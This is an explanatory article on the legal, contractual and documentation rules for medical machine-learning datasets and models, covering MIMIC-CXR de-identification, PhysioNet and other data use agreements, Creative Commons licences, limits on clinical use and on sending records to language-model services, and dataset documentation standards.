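# Rules for using and releasing medical machine-learning datasets and models: documentation, limitation statements and restrictions on patient care

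## What is released and who sets the rules

Medical machine learning uses patient data to build models that read scans, predict the course of an illness or summarise records. Few research groups can collect such data themselves, so most use collections that a hospital or university has released. A release may contain data, program code, or a finished model to download and run. It nearly always comes with conditions. Users typically have to keep the data private, cite the source, publish their own code, describe known weaknesses and avoid using the model in patient care until someone has tested it properly. Some of these duties come from a contract or a law, others from a journal's policy or a single line on a web page, and the consequences of ignoring them vary widely.

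In 1980 researchers at MIT and Boston's Beth Israel Hospital released 48 half-hour heart recordings on magnetic tape, with a label on every beat. *From PhysioNet to foundation models* (Clifford, 2026) calls this the first open-access health database. *The Power of Open Health Data* (Gorijavolu, Armengol de la Hoz and colleagues, 2026) dates the first release of MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records from the same hospital, to 1997. PhysioNet, the website that now distributes both, opened in 1999. Large sets of chest X-rays came later, when deep learning created a demand for labelled images. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, released 108,948 X-rays of 32,717 patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In 2019 Stanford researchers released *CheXpert*, a set of 224,316 images, the University of Alicante released about 161,000 images, and the MIMIC team released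 377,110. Around that time AI researchers proposed two standard documents to go with such releases. The datasheet is a list of questions about where a dataset came from, and the model card is a short statement of what a model is for.

### From one X-ray to a clinical tool

The online documentation of MIMIC includes a report on the frontal and side X-rays of a woman whose doctors suspected a pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall). The radiologist saw a large new effusion on the left, a small new one on the right and cloudy areas in the lower right lung, but no pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung). Under "impression", the radiologist wrote only "Large left pleural effusion". At this stage the images and the report were ordinary hospital records.

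*MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team turned such records into research data. They listed every patient who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then collected all chest X-rays and reports for those patients from the same years. They gave each patient and each examination a random number. They also shifted each patient's dates by a fixed amount into the years 2100 to 2200, which preserves the interval between two X-rays but not the season or the weekday. X-ray machines often burn text into the image, sometimes including a name or birth date, so the team used software to search the pixels for lettering and cover any suspected text with black boxes. In the reports, software replaced names, dates and similar details with three underscores, so the woman above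 appears as a "___ year old woman".

The team then checked the result by hand. Two people looked at each of 6,900 images and found nothing identifying. In 2,238 reports, the software had missed 8 of 9,778 identifying words or numbers. Most of the eight were names or initials of staff, and the team deleted them all. At that rate, the full set of 227,835 reports would still contain roughly 800 identifying words or numbers, though probably few would identify a patient.

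The images are a harder problem, because a chest X-ray can identify a person somewhat as a fingerprint can. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* describes a network trained to judge whether two X-rays show the same person. On pairs from CheXpert, which it had not trained on, the network scored 0.987 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Someone who already held a named X-ray of the woman could, in principle, find her other images in a public set. De-identification satisfies the US health privacy law, HIPAA, but does not rule out this kind of matching, which is one reason that access to MIMIC still requires a signed agreement.

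A model needs labels before it can learn from the images. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a derived dataset that supplies them. The team converted the images to a common picture format and ran two programs over the reports to attach up to 14 labels to each examination. Where a report has an impression section, the programs read only that section. For the woman above, this should give a positive label for pleural effusion and nothing else, because the cloudy areas and the absence of a pneumothorax appear only in the longer "findings" section. A blank label in this dataset is therefore not evidence that a problem was absent.

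Accuracy also varies from label to label. Johnson and colleagues had a radiologist label 687 reports by hand and compared the programs' labels with these. They used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls with both missed and false mentions. The programs reached 0.973 for mentions of pleural effusion but only 0.462 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest. A model trained on the enlarged cardiomediastinum label is therefore learning from fairly unreliable data, and the image files don't show this.

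To train a neural network, developers show it many labelled images and adjust its parameters, usually millions of numbers, until its outputs come close to the labels. The checkpoint is the file that stores the final numbers. Anyone who has it can run the model without seeing any patient records. The free software library *TorchXRayVision* (2021) offers several checkpoints trained on different combinations of public chest X-ray sets, and users can download and load one with a single line of code. Given the woman's frontal X-ray, such a model would return a number between 0 and 1 for effusion and for each of up to 17 other findings.

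The developers rescale the model's raw scores so that 0.5 marks the cut-off that best separated patients with and without the finding in held-back data. If that cut-off was a raw score of 0.2, then 0.2 becomes 0.5 and 0.6 becomes 0.75. An output of 0.75 therefore does not mean the patient has a 75% chance of having an effusion. The developers put "NOT FOR MEDICAL USE" on the first page of their paper.

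To make a clinical tool, a company must also fix one version of a model, connect it to the hospital's image archive, declare an intended use and take the product through the regulator's process. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such product, a commercial system from Annalise.ai that looks for up to 124 findings. It has two separate intended uses: marking findings on the image to help a clinician read it, and working in the background to move suspicious X-rays up the reading queue. For the second use, each hospital must decide beforehand which findings count as suspicious.

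### How people test a model along the way

Internal validation means testing a model on patients held back from the source of its training data. External validation means testing a finished model on patients from places or periods that its builders did not use. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the model runs on live patient data, but the people giving care never see its output. A randomised trial randomly assigns patients, or whole days or clinics, to care with or without the tool and compares the outcomes.

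Internal validation takes the fewest resources of these and is the easiest to get wrong. Johnson and colleagues kept all of a patient's images in the same part of their data, because testing a model on patients whose images were used to train it can inflate its results. (Machine-learning researchers also call the data they tune a model on a "validation set", which is different.) Good internal results may not carry over to another hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested this with 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, and found that the model's performance on data from other hospitals varied.

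In Greater Manchester, Bramley and colleagues ran the Annalise system silently in seven hospital trusts on 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested. They also ran it on older X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer. The setting they chose flagged 95.87% of the cancers and about 22% of the ordinary X-rays. The first figure overstates how well the system detects cancer because it excludes cancers that people missed. The original radiologist had already reported an abnormality in every one of the confirmed cases. The team also did not follow up the ordinary patients, and instead assumed that 1% of them had a detectable cancer. This evidence is probably good enough for choosing a setting before live use, but it does not show whether patients will do better.

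In the largest randomised trial here, an AI tool sped up X-ray reports but, disappointingly, did not clearly speed up cancer diagnosis. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays from five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, the tool moved abnormal X-rays to the front of the queue. It was already an approved medical device, and earlier tests had shown high accuracy, according to a companion study, *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*. The median time to a radiologist's report was 34.1 hours with the reordered queue and 47 hours without it. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days in both groups. The median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the reordered queue and 46 days without it, a difference that chance easily explains.

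Woznitza and colleagues think the likely cause is that hospitals lacked the capacity to report immediately and arrange the next tests. Staff had the AI's findings in both groups, so the trial measured the effect of reordering the queue, not whether the findings themselves help.

### Why medicine has rules of its own

That trial illustrates one reason for the extra caution, which is that a tool can be accurate, approved and fast without shortening patients' waits. A benchmark score is even weaker evidence of a benefit. There is also little evidence from real records for newer kinds of model. Stanford HAI's *Advancing Responsible Healthcare AI with Longitudinal EHR Datasets* (2025) cites a review in which only 5% of studies of language models in healthcare used data from electronic health records.

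The original purpose of the data matters too. Foehringer Merchant, in *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard*, quotes PhysioNet's technical director, Tom Pollard, as saying that hospitals collected data "primarily to support immediate patient care". The radiologist did not write the woman's report to train a model and had no reason to list everything that was normal. People who later use the data often lack the clinical training to suspect such omissions. Gorijavolu and colleagues found that computer science is the main field of 43% of the papers citing MIMIC. They also found authors from 105 countries. Some of these authors may not treat patients, and many of those who do treat quite different patients from those of one teaching hospital in Boston.

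Johnson and colleagues report that the hospital's ethics board waived patient consent for MIMIC-CXR because the project did not affect anyone's care and the team removed identifying details. Asking some 65,000 former emergency patients for consent would have been impractical, and asking them again for each new study even more so. Researchers therefore use patients' X-rays without the patients' agreement to any particular project, and limits on what researchers may do with the images partly make up for that.

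### Five sources of rules

Only one of the five sources of rules below is law in the ordinary sense. A data use agreement is a private contract that a court may enforce. Most of the others depend on professional habit and the power of editors and organisers to refuse work that does not comply.

| Source | Who issues the rules | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Data use agreements and licences | The institution that holds the data, or the owner of the code or model | Loss of access; in principle, a lawsuit |
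| Dataset and model documentation | The people who built the dataset or model | Usually nothing, unless a licence or contract repeats the condition |
| Reporting guidelines | Groups of researchers, statisticians and editors | Reviewers or editors ask for changes |
| Journal, conference and repository policies | Editors, conference organisers and repository staff | Rejection, removal or retraction |
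| Medical device law | Legislatures and regulators | Orders to withdraw a product, fines, in some countries prosecution |

The first rules a researcher meets are in agreements and licences. Users of MIMIC promise PhysioNet, among other things, to use the data only for scientific research. Either side may end the agreement at any time, but the user's duties continue afterwards. The agreement does not list any fines. Stanford AIMI's *AIMI Shared Datasets* are free for non-commercial research, but companies need a separate licence to use them commercially.

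Documentation is less binding than a contract. The warning on the TorchXRayVision paper describes what the developers intended, but a clinic would not break a contract just by ignoring it. Reviewers and editors enforce reporting guidelines. CONSORT, the guideline for randomised trials, calls for a diagram of how many participants entered and left a study, which is why readers can see that Woznitza and colleagues started with 97,731 X-rays and excluded 4,405. Omitting the diagram would have been legal, though bad practice.

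Organisers of conferences and competitions can be stricter because they control something researchers want. In the PhysioNet Challenges, yearly contests run with a cardiology computing conference, teams must submit both the trained model and the code that trained it. The organisers then retrain the model to see whether they get the same results. Clifford, who leads the contests, finds it "shocking" that most code people post online is only the trained model.

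Device law differs from the other four because a company or hospital cannot opt out of it by declining to sign or publish. Whether it applies depends mainly on the intended use, so the same network can be a research object on a website and a regulated product in a hospital. HIPAA is also law, but in this example it governs the hospital that releases the records more than the person who downloads them.

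The sources can also conflict. Journals prefer papers to include example images, but *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* used MIMIC-CXR, whose users agree not to share the data. When the researchers asked the MIMIC team about this, the team replied in August 2024 that the ban covered every image, including those already in the public domain. The researchers printed similar X-rays from the NIH set instead.

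## Reading a dataset's terms before using it

The terms of a medical dataset can be in a contract, a licence or a sentence on the download page, and some datasets have all three. A researcher first has to work out which document applies. Most data on PhysioNet is open to anyone who follows the attached licence. For MIMIC and other "credentialed" datasets, applicants describe themselves and their research, name a reference, take an online course in research ethics and privacy law, and then sign a data use agreement. Approval typically takes one to two weeks, according to PhysioNet's help page *What is credentialing?*, but according to a June 2026 post in its *Latest News*, staffing changes have made significant delays likely.

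PhysioNet gives the version number 1.5.0 to several texts, so the number alone doesn't identify which one a user has signed. The credentialed agreement has a companion licence with slightly different wording. A separate agreement for "restricted" datasets limits the purpose of use in the same way but doesn't require training. PhysioNet's "contributor review" agreement limits use to scientific research without adding "and no other". MIT-LCP's *license-and-dua*, an online archive from the MIT laboratory behind PhysioNet, holds copies of the agreements, but it is still sensible to save the exact text on the day of signing.

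Some people cannot get access to a dataset even if they agree to its terms. Since July 2025, PhysioNet has blocked certain controlled-access datasets for users who connect from, or have affiliations in, China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. It did so to comply with a US Department of Justice rule on transfers of bulk sensitive personal data. An international team therefore needs to check every member's access.

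### The ten clauses of the PhysioNet agreement

PhysioNet's credentialed agreement has ten clauses written in the first person, so each user makes the promises individually. In clauses 1 and 2, users promise not to try to identify any person or institution in the data, and to take reasonable care that nothing they publish identifies one. Because clause 1 forbids the attempt itself, someone who ran an X-ray matching network over MIMIC-CXR to look for a neighbour would break it even if the search failed.

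In clause 3, the user promises not to share access with anyone else, and in clause 4, to keep the data secure. PhysioNet's staff read the sharing ban strictly, and every member of a team or class needs individual approval. A shared folder that a whole laboratory can open is a breach if even one member lacks approval. Under clause 5, a user who finds an identifying detail that the de-identification software missed must promptly email its location to PhysioNet. The MIMIC-CXR team found such misses in its own check, so anyone who reads a lot of reports should expect to send such an email at some point.

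Clause 6 limits use of the data to scientific research and is the hardest of the ten clauses to apply. Clauses 7 and 8 require applicants to submit proof of their training and state the general purpose of their use. Clause 9 requires users to publish their code alongside openly published results. Clause 10 covers termination.

The agreement has no rule for what users must do with their copies once it ends, but other owners' agreements do. Harvard Medical School's *ReXGradient-160K Non-Commercial Data Access and Use Agreement* covers 273,004 chest X-rays that the company Gradient Health provided to Harvard. When that agreement ends, users must destroy the data and, if Harvard asks, certify that they have done so. BIMCV's *PADCHEST Dataset Research Use Agreement* covers PadChest, the University of Alicante's chest X-ray set, which a medical image bank in Valencia distributes. After a violation,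 BIMCV can demand every copy back, even from users who did not cause it.

The rules on sharing data within a team also differ. Harvard lets a user share ReXGradient with employees, fellows, students and agents who need it for the same project and have matching obligations. This is more convenient than PhysioNet's rule, but two other Harvard terms are awkward in practice. Users may download only the data their project needs. Yet the dataset's page explains how to join all the image files into one large archive before extracting anything, so a project that needs a few hundred images has no obvious way to comply. Users must also check for updates and destroy outdated versions. That makes sense if a patient's name turns up in an old file, but it could prevent anyone from rerunning a published experiment on the original data.

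None of these owners lets users share copies with outsiders without permission. The rules on what a paper may print are less clear. According to PhysioNet's help page, authors may not publish individual MIMIC images or notes without the patient's explicit consent. PhysioNet recommends synthetic examples or, if necessary, examples already published in the original MIMIC papers. This is slightly more lenient than the MIMIC team's blanket refusal in 2024, so an author who needs a real example should probably ask again and keep the reply.

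A dataset's terms can require more than a citation when researchers publish their results. *A Global Review of Publicly Available Datasets Containing Fundus Images* covers 121 sets of photographs of the back of the eye. Some had no conditions on publishing results, others required a citation, and some required researchers to send their results to the dataset's authors and wait for permission to publish. It is better to find such a condition before doing the work, because it allows the data's owner to block the publication of unwelcome results.

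### What counts as scientific research

PhysioNet users request the data "for the sole purpose of lawful use in scientific research" and promise to use it "for this purpose and no other". The agreement's ten clauses do not define scientific research or contain the words "clinical" or "commercial". An ordinary academic study clearly qualifies, but three other kinds of work are harder to classify.

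The companion licence is unclear about teaching. Its preamble offers the data for "research and educational purposes", but its sixth clause allows scientific research "and no other". The paper for *VinDr-CXR*, a chest X-ray set on PhysioNet, describes the licence as covering scientific research and education. PhysioNet's help page bars sharing data within classes but does not bar class exercises themselves. A course in which every student has individual access is therefore probably acceptable, although the sixth clause does not quite support it.

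If a company's staff compare five models on MIMIC and publish the results, their work fits the agreement's wording as well as the same paper from a university would, because the agreement does not mention who employs the user. Training a product's model on MIMIC is harder to justify. The company could argue that product development involves real research, but the phrases "sole purpose" and "no other" count against a project with a second, commercial aim.

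Other owners set explicit rules for commercial or non-academic use. BIMCV considers each request for non-academic research separately, while Stanford and Harvard prohibit commercial use. PhysioNet hosts a dataset derived from recordings of children's voices that is available for non-commercial research only. This restriction suggests that PhysioNet's standard wording does not exclude all commercial research, but the evidence is weak because the people who released the data may only have wanted to be explicit. The safest course for a company is to describe the product in its application, as invited in clause 8, and get a written answer before training anything.

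Hospital quality projects are the third difficult case. HHS, the US health department, defines research in its ethics rules as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". By that definition, most quality improvement is not research. HHS gives the example of a radiology clinic that keeps a database of radiation doses to check whether overexposures have fallen. Plans to publish an account of a project don't determine whether it is research. If a hospital introduces an untested intervention partly to gather scientific evidence about whether it works, the project may well count as research.

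The HHS definition does not govern PhysioNet's contract, but a US hospital's ethics office is likely to use it. Suppose a hospital wants to use MIMIC to choose the alarm threshold for its own intensive-care unit. If the hospital classifies this as quality improvement, it may avoid the ethics review that research would need, but the work then seems to fall outside the scientific research that clause 6 permits. The hospital could instead design the project as a study with findings meant for other hospitals, and accept whatever review that requires.

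### Sending records to a language model

Clause 3 dates from before researchers routinely sent text to commercial language models, and it does not mention them. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) interpreted the clause as a ban on sending records to ChatGPT or through the programming interfaces of companies like OpenAI. It suggested four alternatives: Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude. Azure users had to opt out of human review, in which Microsoft's staff may read text to look for abuse.

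PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), posted on September 24, 2025, is more cautious. It has no list of suggested services, and PhysioNet explicitly declines to endorse any, because it cannot check how they handle data. The notice covers MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV, MIMIC-CXR and their derivatives. There are two key requirements:

- An outside language-model service must not store or retain MIMIC data.
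- The researcher, not PhysioNet or the service, is responsible for complying with the agreement.

PhysioNet strongly recommends running a model locally. Researchers who use a cloud service should verify that it does not retain the data, train on it, or let people review it. Advertised zero retention may not be enough, because the service may still log or cache text internally. Researchers should not use a service if they cannot fully verify what it does.

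Only zero retention appears under "requirements", while the checks on training and human review appear under "recommendations". It would still be unwise to treat those checks as optional, because a provider employee who reads a patient's record is "anyone else" in the plain sense of clause 3, and a model trained on the record may later reproduce it.

Running models locally is the simplest approach to defend. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) used MIMIC-IV records and notes and sent no record-level text to any online service. Local models also avoid the problem of a provider changing its policy during a study, but many of the strongest models are available only as online services.

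*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) reports a careful cloud study of 13 models on 614 questions about MIMIC-III radiology reports. The researchers used only Bedrock and Vertex AI, and confirmed that neither provider would keep the text after processing it, train on it or let staff read it. They also kept report text out of their public code. Some prompts included worked examples from the dataset, which the code fetches when it runs, so only someone with PhysioNet access can reproduce those prompts.

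Other papers report less. The compliance statement in *CliniCIRCA* (2026) covers retention and training but not human review. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) used Azure through a university account, with the contract that HIPAA prescribes for companies handling patient data. The team applied for and received a setting that switches off human review, but their ethics statement does not mention retention. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), which used MIMIC-IV among other datasets, states that the researchers followed OpenAI's and Google's terms of service, which are separate from PhysioNet's rules. None of these omissions shows a breach, since the researchers may have had the right settings and not described them, but readers cannot check whether they did.

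A researcher who wants to comply could proceed as follows:

1. Try a local model first. PhysioNet's help page places no restrictions on these.
2. If a local model is not good enough, use an institutional account and confirm the three points on retention, training and human review for the specific service and settings. An opt-out from human review may need a separate application.
3. Save dated copies of the provider's policy and the account settings, and check them again during the project.
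4. Keep records out of every other online tool. This presumably includes a coding assistant that can open data files, even if the researcher only wants help with the code.
5. Name the service and all three settings in the paper.

Using a cloud computer does not in itself breach the terms. PhysioNet distributes some of its largest datasets through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Problems arise when a user sends the text to a service that may keep it or show it to someone.

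### Explicit bans on use in patient care

The PhysioNet agreement restricts use in patient care only by implication. Stanford, BIMCV and Harvard restrict it explicitly, but their wordings differ more than they first appear to.

*INSPECT* (Huang, Huo and colleagues, 2023) reproduces Stanford's research use agreement for a set of 23,248 CT scans from patients at risk of a blocked lung artery. The agreement describes the dataset as "non-clinical, Research Use Only" and forbids anyone from using or relying on "data or images generated through the use of" the dataset in diagnosis or patient care. Clause 8 of PadChest's terms contains almost the same prohibition but lacks the word "non-clinical".

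The phrase about generated data seems to cover a model's output. Training a model is a use of the dataset, and a prediction about a new patient is data that the model generates. The phrase could also be read more narrowly, as covering only things made directly from the dataset, such as synthetic scans. But a clinician would have little reason to rely on a synthetic scan when treating a real patient, so the broader reading makes better sense of the clause.

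Harvard's terms restrict use of the data itself. ReXGradient users agree not to use it "in connection with the diagnosis or treatment of human subjects". "Human subjects" is a research ethics term that, on its own, might exclude patients who are not in a study. Users separately agree to a ban on "any commercial or clinical activities", which covers those patients too.

The table below applies the four wordings to a model that a university team has trained on the dataset. In the benchmark paper, the team tests the model on held-back images. Clinicians see the model's output and may act on it in the prospective study, but not in the silent trial. In the last case, a company sells the model for routine care. The answers are interpretations of the text, not rulings by the dataset's owners.

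| Terms | Key wording | Benchmark paper | Silent trial | Study that informs care | Deployed product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet credentialed agreement | "scientific research", "for this purpose and no other" | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Probably not |
| Stanford agreement for INSPECT | "non-clinical"; no generated data "used or relied upon in the diagnosis or provision of patient care" | Yes, if non-commercial | Probably | No | No |
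| PadChest, clause 8 | Same ban on relying on generated data, without "non-clinical" | Yes; non-academic users need approval | Probably | No | No |
| ReXGradient-160K | Not "in connection with the diagnosis or treatment of human subjects"; no "clinical activities" | Yes, if non-commercial | Doubtful | No | No |

A silent trial should be acceptable under the Stanford and PadChest wordings as long as nobody relies on the model's output. Harvard's phrase "in connection with" is broader. It arguably covers a silent trial of a diagnostic model, because the trial compares the model's output with real patients' diagnoses. The word "non-clinical" in Stanford's agreement raises a similar but milder doubt, because a trial can take place in a clinic without affecting anyone's care.

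Silent trials also pose a practical problem if researchers see that the model has flagged a likely cancer that the radiologist missed. Most doctors would feel obliged to tell someone. But if the hospital recalls the patient because of the flag, it has relied on generated data in providing care, which both Stanford and BIMCV forbid. Asking a radiologist to reread the scan independently would help, but the flag would still have prompted the rereading. The team should agree on a plan with the ethics board and the dataset's owner before the trial starts, or train the model on other data.

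The PhysioNet agreement leaves unclear whether the data may be used in a prospective study that informs care. Such a study can be scientific research, and none of the agreement's ten clauses mentions patient treatment. But the study also serves to treat its participants, so research may not be its "sole purpose". A cautious team would ask PhysioNet. PhysioNet's permission would not replace ethics review or compliance with medical device law.

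A deployed product fits the PhysioNet wording badly because routine care is not research. A company might reply that the research ended when training ended, and that the product contains a model and no patient records. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) weakens this argument, because it treats derived models as sensitive and recommends sharing them only under the same agreement as the source data. A company could make the same argument about ReXGradient, whose ban covers use of "the Data", but the phrase "in connection with" makes it harder to sustain. The argument is weakest against Stanford's and BIMCV's wordings.

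### What Creative Commons licences restrict

Many medical datasets carry a standard Creative Commons licence instead of a custom agreement. The letters in the licence's name show its conditions. BY means that users must credit the source, NC that they may not use the material commercially, and SA that they must license any adaptations they share under the same terms. None of these conditions mentions patient care.

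A non-commercial (NC) clause does not ban clinical use, although people often take it to mean "research only". The licences define non-commercial use as use "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". As Creative Commons' *NonCommercial interpretation* explains, this depends on the purpose of the use, not on who the user is. A company may publish a benchmark paper on NC images if the paper's main purpose is not commercial. A charity that runs a free screening clinic could probably use a model trained on them to read patients' scans. If a university sold the same model to a manufacturer, that would probably be commercial, even though no patient was involved. A licence without an NC clause, such as CC BY, does not mean that anyone has found the data fit for clinical use.

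Owners sometimes add a line such as "not for clinical use" beside a Creative Commons licence. According to Creative Commons, an owner's explanation of what NonCommercial (NC) means never becomes part of the licence, and owners who impose further binding limits must not present the result under the Creative Commons name. The added line might still bind a user who had to accept it as a separate contract before downloading, but otherwise it is closer to a warning. Under Creative Commons' *Attribution NonCommercial ShareAlike 4.0 International* (2022), people who pass the material on may not add legal terms that stop others from doing what the licence permits. Someone who relabels and republishes images released under this licence therefore cannot add a clinical ban.

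These licences also cover only copyright and a few similar rights, so a patient's privacy rights may still limit what a user can do. Most of the Cancer Imaging Archive's collections are under CC BY, which allows commercial as well as scientific and educational use. To protect privacy, the archive's *Data Usage Policy* also requires every user to agree not to try to identify patients.

The licence's conditions apply only where copyright permission is needed. Whether training a model needs permission is contested, and Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI Issue Brief Jan 2026* (2026) counts more than 50 lawsuits about AI training in the United States alone. If a country's courts decide that training falls under an exception to copyright, an NC condition will not prevent a company there from training on the images. A data use agreement would still apply, because the user's promise does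 not depend on copyright. However, an owner cannot withdraw a Creative Commons licence from people who keep to its conditions, whereas PhysioNet can end its agreement at any time.

Short licence labels are a poor guide to a dataset's terms. *Addressing challenges in radiomics research*, a review of open cancer imaging datasets, lists the licence of the lung cancer collection NSCLC-Radiomics as "CC 3.0" and describes most such licences as allowing commercial use. The Cancer Imaging Archive's policy, however, has listed that collection among those closed to commercial applications. ScanCode LicenseDB files the *ReXGradient-160K Non-Commercial Data Access and Use Agreement* under "Non-Commercial", which matches the title but omits the agreement's ban on clinical activities. A hospital that searched the database for terms without commercial limits would skip ReXGradient without learning of that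 ban, and one that planned a free clinical service might not notice it.

Researchers who combine datasets have to read the terms of each one. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* used three sets of eye photographs. RFMiD was under CC BY 4.0, which allows redistribution with credit. ODIR-5K had terms that users accept on registration, which permit research but give no right to redistribute. APTOS 2019 came under the rules of an online competition. The researchers recorded each set's terms separately and released no images, even from RFMiD, which allowed it. They published their code, the rules for matching labels, the split between training and test images, and the model's predictions, so that anyone who obtains the three sets from their owners can repeat the work.

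## Documenting where a dataset came from and what it lacks

Even when a dataset's terms allow a project, the data may not suit it, and a researcher usually can't tell from the files alone. Anyone can count the X-rays, but only the curators, the people who build and release the dataset, know why one clinic's patients are absent or who entered the labels. They record this in the dataset's documentation. As *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* points out, health data usually come from routine care or earlier studies and keep the limits of those settings, so curators often cannot remove the flaws. They can at least describe them well enough for researchers to reject a dataset that doesn't suit their project.

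### Datasheets, Healthsheet and STANDING Together

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet in 2018. It is a questionnaire that dataset curators answer in their own words, and it has seven parts: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. It is meant for AI datasets of every kind, and some of its examples involve tweets and film ratings. Healthsheet, by Negar Rostamzadeh and colleagues, adapts the questionnaire to health data.

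General datasheet questions can get wrong answers when the data is medical. Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2021) filled in a datasheet for Stanford's CheXpert in *Structured dataset documentation*. They answered "No" to a question about whether the dataset contains sensitive data, although the question gives health data as an example and CheXpert is a set of X-rays with medical findings attached. They probably meant that the images no longer carry names, which is a different point. Questions written for hospitals should make this kind of mistake less likely.

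The STANDING Together recommendations focus on bias, particularly whether some groups of patients are missing, mismeasured or mislabelled more than others. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents 29 items, 18 for people who document datasets and 11 for people who use them. Many of the 18 were developed from the datasheet and Healthsheet. The paper recommends using both questionnaires as well, because they cover matters other than bias. For a new medical dataset, a sensible approach is to fill in Healthsheet and then check the result against the 18 items.

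The programme began in December 2021 with a survey of experts and a review of existing standards. The review, *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications*, found wide agreement that health data should be diverse, but the existing guidance was too general to apply easily. The team then drafted 30 items and put them through a Delphi process, in which participants vote and comment, then vote again on a revised text. The first round had 194 participants, the second had 106, and a third, on a single item that came up late, had 71. At a two-day meeting in Birmingham in June 2023, 26 people reviewed 32 items and dropped three.

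Alderman and colleagues report that more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, but the 58 include countries where people only looked at the drafts on the project's website. The Delphi voters came from 25 countries. The online votes were a weak filter, since an item would have been dropped only if 75% of voters opposed it, and none was. At the meeting, an item needed 70% of the votes in favour, so the 26 people there largely made the final choice. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired survey respondents may accept most items, and that working online and in English excluded some people. This is decent evidence that a broad group finds the items reasonable, but nobody in the process tested whether following them leads to fairer models.

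### What to write

The table contrasts vague entries with useful ones for an invented set of chest X-rays.

| Part | Too vague | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and dates | Images from a large hospital | Emergency department of one public hospital, 2016–2020; new X-ray machines in March 2018 |
| Inclusion rules | Suitable images only | First frontal X-ray of each visit; 1,204 of 31,560 dropped because a name was visible |
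| Who is missing | Diverse patients | Nobody under 16; ethnicity unknown for 22%, mostly night arrivals |
| Labels | Expert labels | Two radiologists per image, a third for disagreements; the first two agreed on 81% of pneumonia labels |
| Missing values | Some gaps | Smoking status blank for 35%; blank means nobody asked |
| Known errors | May contain errors | In a hand check of 1,000 images, 5 side views had the label "frontal" |
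| Unsuitable uses | Use with caution | Not for children, and not for estimating how common pneumonia is |
| Maintenance | Contact the authors | Named team and address; dated list of corrections; old versions stay online |

Alderman and colleagues define a dataset's origin as the setting in which someone first recorded the data: the kind of care, the location and the type of health system (item 1.1d). Curators should also explain why they chose that source and what patients knew about the use of their data. People in a clinical trial, for example, had to meet its entry criteria, so their records may differ from those of ordinary patients with the same illness. The rest of the document is of little use when nobody knows the origin, as with some popular stroke and diabetes tables on the data-sharing site Kaggle.

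Documenting a dataset's dates matters because hospitals replace machines and change their tests and treatments, so a model trained on old data may not fit current practice (item 1.1f). It matters more for a dataset like MIMIC-CXR, where the shifted dates prevent users from looking for such changes by calendar year.

Documentation should give the reasons for inclusion rules and their likely effects (item 1.1e). The CheXpert team left out every image that contained identifying information. If older machines printed names on images more often, this rule removed a larger share of their images. A count of exclusions at each step, like the flow diagram in a trial report, would help users notice this.

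The entry on missing groups should begin with who is present, how the curators defined the groups, and what share of patients are recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say" (items 1.2a and 1.2b). Totals are not enough, because a dataset can be half female and still contain hardly any women who had a heart attack. *The Venus score for the assessment of the quality and trustworthiness* also calls for joint counts, such as the number of women with and without a disease. Users also need to know whether patients stated their own ethnicity or someone else assigned it. If a whole field is absent, *Structuring Variability in Human Gait Datasets*, a review of recordings of people walking, recommends stating whether nobody collected it, the curators hold it back, or they left it out for ethical reasons. This helps researchers know whether the data exists for them to request.

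Labels need the most explanation, because a label's name may not match what it measures. Alderman and colleagues cite an algorithm that used past healthcare costs as a proxy for how much care people needed. Black patients had historically received fewer resources, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Under item 1.3f, curators describe who chose the labels and how people or software assigned them, and flag any such proxy. They should also report error rates for each label separately, because the programs that labelled MIMIC-CXR were excellent on one finding and poor on another.

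Specialists disagree too. In *VIDS*, Muthu and Shalen (2026) took 100 patients from LIDC-IDRI, a public set of chest CT scans in which four radiologists marked lung nodules (small growths). When two or more radiologists had outlined the same nodule, the average overlap score was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. In 11 patients, no nodule had marks from more than one radiologist. A user who sees only the final outlines would not know how much the radiologists disagreed.

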